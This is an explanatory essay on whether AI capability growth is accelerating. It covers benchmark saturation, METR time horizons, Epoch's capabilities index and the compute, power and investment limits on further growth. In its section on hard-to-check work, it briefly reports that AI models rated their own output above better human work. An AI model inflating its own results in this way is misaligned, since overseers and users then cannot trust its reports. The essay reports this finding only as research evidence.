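Researchers measure most AI abilities with benchmarks, most of which give a score between 0 and 100 per cent. The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Agents clearly became much better at this work within 13 months, but percentage scores are a poor way to tell whether they were improving faster at the end of that period than at the start.

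### Why percentage scores follow an S-shaped curve

Test designers often describe a system's ability by a number, θ, and a task's difficulty by another number, b, on the same scale. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The constant a measures how sharply the task separates weak systems from strong ones. A system whose ability θ is far below the task's difficulty b almost always fails. A system succeeds half the time when θ equals b, and more ability can then only raise its success rate from 50 towards 100 per cent.

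The table applies this formula, with a = 1, to three imaginary series of AI systems. Over five years, ability in each series rises from five units below the benchmark's difficulty to five above it. The yearly gain shrinks from 3 units to 1 in the first series, stays at 2 in the second and grows from 1 to 3 in the third.

| Year | Score if ability slows down | Score if ability rises steadily | Score if ability speeds up |
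|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 62% | 27% | 8% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

All three scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. In the first series, the score gains 50 points in the second year, although growth in ability is already slowing. In the third, it gains only 11 points in the last year, when ability is growing fastest. Designers also tend to publish a benchmark while current systems still fail it, so the published scores usually start at the bottom of the curve and soon appear to accelerate.

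The ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning show how the time scores take to rise can mislead as a measure of the speed of progress. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version when Chollet and colleagues published *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, about 18 months later. On the third version, the best models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9 per cent that September, six months later. The shorter time need not mean that progress was three times as fast, because it also depends on how far a test's tasks are above the level of current systems and how much they vary in difficulty. Scores also depend on how the test is run. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, measured 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on the third version with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per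 cent with the standard one.

OpenAI also reports 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The newsletter Latent Space described both tests as completely saturated. Even a much better model could gain only two more points on that tier.

Converting percentages into odds removes the bend, because in the formula each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The odds on the Remote Labor Index rose from 1 to 39 in October 2025 to about 1 to 1.4 in November 2026, a 27-fold increase. Anthropic's table also gives about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, so the best odds grew about tenfold in the first 11 months and 2.6-fold in the next two. Growth per month was faster in the second period, but that figure compares only two models, from different companies.

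### METR's time horizons

METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a scale with no fixed upper end. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined two existing sets of tasks with 66 new, shorter ones. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. They range from looking up a fact to building and debugging complex software. METR later expanded the collection to 228 tasks, the longest of which takes a person about 30 hours.

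To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and usually has several attempt each one. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 29 per cent of the tasks, it has too few usable attempts and uses an expert's figure instead. These professionals start each task without background knowledge, so according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is better understood as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer than for someone who already knows the project.

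Each AI system attempts every task about six times. METR then fits a curve for the probability p that the system completes a task that takes a person t minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β is the amount by which the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task length doubles. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and its odds halve with every doubling of task length. It would complete two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, would be half an hour.

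These figures are averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it completed about a third on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Since 2019, the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months, though the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, so the evidence at that stage favoured weak acceleration across the full six years.

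Later estimates pointed to shorter doubling times. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave about 210 days for the historical trend, 185 for 2024 and 135 for the first eight months of 2025. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 for models released from 2023 onwards. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for the later period was about 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158.

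A fall in the doubling time from about 200 days to 130 is strong acceleration, but part of it came from the change of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time for models from 2023 onwards was 165 days, so the new tasks alone shortened it by a fifth. The interval around the 165-day estimate, 129 to 211 days, includes the estimate for the whole period, so METR could not have ruled out a constant rate using the old tasks.

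### How far to trust the horizons

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, for instance, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the real growth would be faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

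The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found another problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and o3, so this might seem to explain the apparent speed-up.

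It probably does not. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, so METR's horizons do not jump across the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability using a model that allows for the flat stretch. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic chart, so a change of pace in one would appear in the other. The two statisticians did not dispute the exponential growth, but they saw no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks.

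The most recent time horizons are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at the current rate. METR has too few tasks that the best systems fail, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Metavert also reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The test was designed to have no upper limit but now has one, at the stage where any feedback loop in AI research would start to matter.

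METR's chart in this form ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos. METR published a replacement that November, with tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that AI abilities are also "getting harder to measure".

### Epoch AI's index and the change of slope

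Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, nearly 40 when it was introduced, into one score. A statistical model like the one above estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Because some systems have taken both easier and harder benchmarks, Epoch can place all of the systems on one scale, and the index keeps rising after individual benchmarks reach their ceilings.

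A point on the index has no natural meaning, unlike an hour of work, but equal gains multiply the odds of success on a given task by roughly the same factor. If the index rises in a straight line over time, the odds therefore grow exponentially, and a steeper line means faster exponential growth.

Epoch AI tested for a change of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the best scores over time. It found that the lines fitted most closely when they met in April 2024, with the leading score rising by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards. It ran the same test on METR's time horizons and found that growth became 40 per cent faster in October 2024. In simulations, the test reliably detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, so it could serve as an early warning.

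The test has two weaknesses. The earlier slope depends partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI considers very uncertain, and an error in them would change the apparent size of the speed-up. The test also assumes that the slope changes at a single point, but Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual.

Epoch therefore ran a broader comparison in April 2026, testing eight curves on each of four measures. The curves ranged from a single straight line, which grew slowest, to a hyperbola, which grew fastest. Another option used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. This penalises a flexible curve that fits past data but predicts badly.

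The pair of lines predicted best overall on the index, METR's horizons and a combined measure of mathematics tests. On these measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a system only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

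| Measure | Strong acceleration? | When and by how much |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year |
| METR's time horizons | Yes | October 2024, about 40 per cent faster |
| Epoch's combined mathematics index | Yes | With the first reasoning models, from September 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 | No sign of it | One steady trend fits best |

### One bend or a rising rate

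An intelligence explosion would require the growth rate to keep rising after the bend in 2024. Epoch's comparison slightly favours a single bend followed by a steady rate, because the pair of lines predicted best. But on any one measure, some continuously accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

Scores since the bend support the same reading, because they have kept rising at nearly the same pace. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 on Epoch's index in September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, a gain of almost 15 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 by September 2026. That is a further 12 points in ten months, or a little over 14 points a year. This comparison assumes that Epoch kept the same scale throughout, and the scores are only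 accurate to within a few points (the interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4).

METR's doubling time also barely changed between January and October 2026, though the new time-horizon estimates were so imprecise that a modest change could have gone undetected. Both series cover public models. In November, METR separately estimated, largely from internal evidence, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

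Explanations for the bend differ over whether it will last. The bend coincided with the first reasoning models and with much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that progress had sped up because developers were rapidly increasing the small share of their compute used for this training. Since the share could not keep growing so fast once it was large, the post predicted that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Epoch's scores up to September 2026 show no such slowdown.

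### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows about speed

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

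In October, OpenAI's models had also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, mostly with a single prompt each. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) and Retraction Watch, the model solved or made progress on 372 of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

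These results are better evidence of the level AI has reached than any mathematics benchmark. Nobody could have trained a system on the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, and a problem that generations of mathematicians failed to solve is not too easy to be a good test. The results are also evidence against an early plateau, at least in mathematics.

These proofs provide much less evidence about the speed of progress. A system can prove a result once its ability and the effort spent are sufficient for that problem. Systems that improve at a constant rate can therefore begin solving many problems within a few weeks if the problems are about equally hard for them. How long a problem stayed open is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, because it reflects how hard the problem was for people and how many of them worked on it. The number of proofs also depends on effort, since a company that tries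 4,000 problems will solve far more than one that tries 40, even with the same model.

Measuring how fast AI is improving at open mathematical problems would require giving several generations of models the same list of problems, with the same instructions and budget. OpenAI's 4,000 problems, about 9 per cent of which were solved or advanced in the first round, could be the start of such a series. For now, the only evidence that AI improved faster at mathematics comes from ordinary tests such as those in Epoch's combined index, and the best scores on several of those tests are already close to the maximum.

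### Müller's measure-target confusion

Researchers may measure a rate of improvement accurately and still be measuring the wrong thing. In *Measuring progress in robotics*, Müller (2019) warns against confusing a measure of progress with the progress that researchers want. One of his examples is universities that judge scientists by their citation counts, which are informative until scientists start working to raise them. He connects this with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor.

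Benchmarks are especially prone to the problem because success on one does not guarantee success elsewhere. For instance, an autonomous car's speed on a closed racing track does not show how well it would cope with traffic. A senior speech-recognition researcher told Müller that shared benchmarks had been extremely useful to the field but had also held it back, because researchers designed their systems for the tests and ignored information the tests left out, such as gestures and facial expressions in video.

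Aiming at benchmarks might inflate scores without distorting their rate of growth, provided developers had always aimed equally hard. But if they began to aim harder in 2024, measured progress would speed up even if wider ability did not. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and METR's tasks and most of the tests behind Epoch's findings can be checked this way. The acceleration in 2024 could therefore reflect faster progress on checkable work in particular. Epoch gives this warning about its own result, and WeirdML, the measure that shows no acceleration, resembles recent training less closely. The agreement between METR's horizons and Epoch's index is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because both mainly test the kinds of work that developers were targeting.

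Tests of work that is harder to check showed large gaps in AI abilities. METR's new tasks included designing AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the AI-designed ones useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They continued to improve exponentially on the tasks that were easier to check.

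Epoch tested six AI models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 earned about 82 per cent of the marks on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. Models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

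Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave several reasons for such gaps. Designers often build benchmarks to compare new AI systems with older ones, not with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their systems specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

Progress on real work could still be fast. In an earlier trial, an Epoch researcher gave AI tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. The best average in October 2026 was 65 per cent, shared by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher a few weeks later. A system can also be very useful without meeting an employee's standard on a whole task.

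Müller recommended improving benchmarks and combining them with tests in real conditions and expert judgement. He also pointed out that high-level machine intelligence, the milestone in his survey with Bostrom, is not a benchmark, since no standard test determines whether a machine can do most human jobs. Epoch's trials come closer to what he recommended, but they are too recent to show whether AI is improving at such work at an increasing rate.

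## Whether processors, storage and investment can keep growing

Since 2020, developers have increased the compute used to train the leading language models about fivefold every year. Better chips account for part of this growth, but most of it comes from larger budgets, which are likely to reach their limit long before chips do.

### Chip speed and price-performance

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies buy. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the speed of its data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in machine learning, doubled every 1.43 years between the mid-2000s and 2025. In the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for physical simulations, speed doubled every two to four years. Launch prices doubled about every five years, so 16-bit speed per dollar rose roughly 41 per cent a year.

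Epoch AI measured price-performance by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. Price-performance grew by 49 per cent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It doubled about every 20 months, the same pace as in Müller's figure for 2000 to 2017. The two figures cover different kinds of hardware, but comparing them shows no sign of the shrinking doubling times that Kurzweil expected.

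Shorter periods can give the false impression that progress in hardware is accelerating strongly. Price-performance improved by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. But a Blackwell chip sold in 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, which is again an improvement of about 49 per cent a year.

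These figures describe peak speed and purchase prices. Many AI developers rent their chips, and by May 2026 the hourly rental price of a graphics processor had risen by about 30 per cent that year because demand had outgrown supply. Developers without long contracts therefore got less computing per dollar, even though chips were improving.

### Memory, storage and training data

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. On Nvidia's data-centre chips, both the size of the memory and the speed of access to it doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, 16-bit arithmetic speed grows about 130-fold in a decade, but memory grows only eightfold. A processor waiting for data runs below its peak speed, so the growth in peak speed overstates the gain on tasks that use a lot of memory.

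Disk storage is a less serious constraint for language models, and storing enough good text is easier than finding it. Vinding was right that the cost of hard drives has been falling more slowly, but a trillion words of plain text take up only about six terabytes, which fits on a single drive.

The datasets used to train large language models tripled in size every year from 2010 to early 2025, according to Our World in Data. Ten more years at that rate would multiply them by 59,000. The stock of text that people have written grows far more slowly, so developers have been using it up. Once they have used most of it, they will need other material, such as text that AI systems generate or problems with answers that a program can check.

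They can also choose better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains usually credited to new algorithms might come from better data. If so, data could remain an important source of progress even after datasets stopped growing, but its contribution would appear in estimates of algorithmic efficiency, not in the number of stored words.

### Capital spending

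The best public record of investment comes from the accounts of the companies that build data centres. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle report their capital spending, meaning what they pay for buildings and equipment. Their combined spending has grown by 70 per cent a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025.

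Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* projected $770 billion for 2026 from a simple extension of this trend, more than the companies and most analysts then expected. The four largest companies, all except Oracle, have since raised their combined guidance from $640 billion or more in January to between $720 and $740 billion in October (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Oracle would need to add only $30 to $50 billion for the five to match the trend. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

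For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars. That would be a record, but only about 37 per cent more than in 2026. Their spending would have to reach about $1.24 trillion to keep growing at 70 per cent a year.

Spending and price-performance together explain how fast the world's supply of AI computing grows. Multiplying their annual growth factors, 1.70 and 1.49, gives 2.5, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth in the total supply has therefore slowed.

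### How the parts multiply

The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's, because they have been taking a larger share of it. For a single training run, the growth of effective compute is the product of three yearly factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

A developer can also get more calculation from the same chips by training for longer. If spending means the price of buying the chips, the formula needs a fourth factor for the length of the run. If it means the cost of using them, such as an hourly fee, spending already rises with the length of the run, and a fourth factor would count the extra time twice.

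Epoch estimates that the cost of a leading training run grows 3.5-fold a year. Price-performance grows 1.49-fold, so compute should grow 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth Epoch found by estimating the compute of individual models. Longer training therefore adds little growth in compute beyond what the growth in cost already accounts for.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of running language models on benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, so Altman's claim of a tenfold fall was at the upper end of that range. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they used only open models, whose prices depend less on changes in competition, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. That left a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about threefold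 a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with two others, which agree with it. Epoch found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the gain is about fourfold a year.

The agreement may be partly luck, because other methods give very different answers. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. Epoch considers a gain of tenfold or more possible, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measured how quickly later models matched an ability that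 an earlier one had already reached. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, but those at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, so the 60-fold figure is weak evidence of how fast the best systems improve.

The table shows what would happen to effective compute if training budgets grew only as fast as the world economy. The growth rate used is 1.9 per cent a year, which Epoch AI took from a long-term OECD projection and used in a forecasting model in 2023.

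| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute grows, with spending up 3.5-fold a year | Effective compute grows, with spending up 1.9% a year | Doubling time rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8.3-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year | from 3.9 to 9.4 months |
| 3-fold | 16-fold a year | 4.6-fold a year | from 3.0 to 5.5 months |
| 10-fold | 52-fold a year | 15-fold a year | from 2.1 to 3.1 months |

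In the middle row, money accounts for 46 per cent of the doublings in effective compute, algorithms for 40 per cent and chips for less than 15 per cent. At the current rate, effective compute would grow about 940,000-fold over five years. If spending slowed down, it would still grow exponentially, but by about 2,000-fold.

The slower case is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the three factors are independent. Researchers test new methods by training models, which takes compute. If budgets stopped growing, researchers couldn't run as many large experiments as they otherwise would, and algorithmic efficiency would probably improve more slowly too, unless AI systems took over enough of the research to compensate.

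### When money becomes the limit

Epoch's 2023 model assumed that the largest training run of that year would cost $61 million and that no run would ever cost more than a certain share of world output. It put that limit somewhere between 0.0137 and 1.46 per cent, or between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of the largest run would reach the lower figure in 2027 and the upper one in 2031.

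So far, spending has grown slightly faster than Epoch's forecast range of 146 to 246 per cent a year. It has risen 3.5-fold a year, which is an increase of 250 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the 3.5-fold trend goes back to 2020 and so includes years before the forecast.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was growing threefold. If both companies grew fourfold a year from a combined share of 20 per cent, and the world's total kept growing threefold, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

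After that they could grow no faster than the world's supply. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need worldwide AI spending to multiply by about 2.7 every year, even if chips improved by 49 per cent annually. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch considers plausible for 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth of world output. Epoch concludes that this is feasible only if AI itself makes the economy grow dramatically faster. Otherwise, it expects compute growth to slow but not stop. Even with flat spending, companies would add new, better chips every year.

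The analysis depends on uncertain figures. Epoch calls its estimates of the companies' compute tentative. It also has little information about the training of closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend in training compute could already have changed without outsiders noticing.

Forecasts of an early limit have done worse than simple extensions of the trend. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes an analysis from early 2025 which predicted that training for reasoning models could keep growing rapidly for only one to two more years. Epoch's index of abilities showed no visible slowdown in the first of those years. The analysts who expected capital spending to fall below its trend in 2026 were also too cautious. But extending a trend works well until a limit is reached, so this record is better evidence about the next year or two than about 2030.

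### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 while its power capacity tripled, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. The company expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth in power capacity will slow from threefold to 2.5-fold a year.

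A single data center can now draw as much electricity as a city uses. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts, while San Diego uses about 800 on average. Microsoft plans a 2,263-megawatt site in Wisconsin for the spring of 2028, which would more than double the record in about 16 months.

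The computing capacity of the largest data centre has been doubling much faster, every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measures capacity by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. The largest site had the equivalent of about 1.1 million in July 2026, and Meta plans one with 3.7 million for January 2028, which would slow the pace to one doubling every ten months. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a project not yet started is unlikely to open in time to change this, though owners could expand the sites they are already building.

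According to the online wiki *Compute & Hardware*, the International Energy Agency projects that all data centres together will use 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. That is an average of 108 gigawatts. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States by the end of 2026, over 24 in China and about 31 in the rest of the world, or roughly 111 in total. Data centres do not run at full capacity all the time, so both figures can be right. Even so, AI companies will have to stop doubling or tripling their power use every year well before 2030, unless the agency's projection is too low.

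American developers have so far found ways around power shortages. SpaceXAI runs Colossus 2, a very large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. To get electricity quickly, the company installed natural gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster there. Such solutions cost money and take time, but getting power is a small problem for a company that already has the chips.

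### Chips without enough processors: Horinger and Colossus 2

China is short of advanced chips rather than electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the country's huge programme of power-station building as its main strength in AI. But American export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying the best chips and the equipment to make them.

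In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI sites, which the chip designer Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use. Blurred, coloured fan blades in some images showed that the cooling was running. They used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. The table combines their result with figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

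| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 41% |

The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Elsewhere, Epoch gives a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1.5 million, which would reduce Horinger's share to about 5 per cent. Despite these uncertainties, Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2.

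Horinger gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. With Nvidia's chips, the same power would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the gap comes from the size of the site. Electricity does not seem to limit that size, since data centres in the area reportedly fill only about 76 per cent of their racks. Huawei's 910C chip is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so matching Colossus 2 would take nearly 1.5 million of them. Huawei had sold 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026.

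Much of the shortage comes from memory. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers close to the processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which expects the gap to narrow to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from nearly three times now. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute.

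A political decision caused this shortage, so it does not mean that the world is about to run out of chips. But supply is tight elsewhere too. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, and the rise in rental prices also suggests tight supply. In 2026 the largest American companies could fund more computing faster than suppliers could deliver it.

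### Can the investors get their money back?

Whether companies can keep funding this investment depends on what they earn from it. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, which rent out computing, in October, and Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. When companies overbuild, prices usually fall and equipment stands idle. Rising rental prices suggest that companies had not overbuilt by the spring of 2026.

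OpenAI's costs are also rising fast. According to media reports, it spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much. In May 2026 Epoch AI had fewer recent figures for OpenAI's revenue than for Anthropic's, so it is harder to judge whether OpenAI's sales are keeping up.

The largest technology companies are profitable, but capital spending is starting to use up their spare cash. Epoch AI found from company filings that capital spending at the five largest was growing by 70 per cent a year, while cash from their operations was growing by 23 per cent. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash in about the third quarter of 2026.

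The forecast was roughly right. Free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was negative in that quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Meta's turned negative a year earlier than Epoch's trend implied, and Alphabet's about two quarters earlier, although a European fine and a large inventory purchase added to Alphabet's shortfall. Fitzgerald calculated that the four largest companies still had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before.

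The companies now have to raise money from outside. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares and that Amazon issued bonds. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it could not cut its spending quickly.

According to S&P Global (2026), such investment cycles usually end when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Companies then invest less for a period. Outside investors had little say in when that point had come while the technology companies paid with their own cash, but they now have more. These investors' decisions also affect far more than one industry, because analysts expect the five companies to make 52 per cent of all capital spending by the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 2028, up from 13 per cent in 2020.

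Reported profits make the position look safer than the cash figures do, because companies spread the cost of a server over its expected life, which Alphabet sets at six years. If chips' performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, it will be about eleven times as high by the end of that period. The old servers can still earn money if computing stays scarce, but if it becomes plentiful, their owners will have to compete with much cheaper machines before they have finished paying for their own.

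Current sales make a collapse in spending unlikely in 2027, but they do not justify many more years of 70 per cent growth. To sustain that growth in spending, revenue would have to grow at a similar rate from a much larger base, and operating cash has been growing only a third as fast. If investment slowed, the existing data centres would remain, so compute would grow more slowly but not shrink.

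### Which growth rates are rising

| Input | Doubling time | Direction of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed, 16-bit arithmetic | 17 months | Steady on average since the mid-2000s |
| Chip performance per dollar | 20 months | Steady on average, with jumps at each new generation |
| Memory on chips | 40 months | Steady on average and much slower than chip speed |
| Text for training language models | 8 months | Steady to early 2025, likely to fall |
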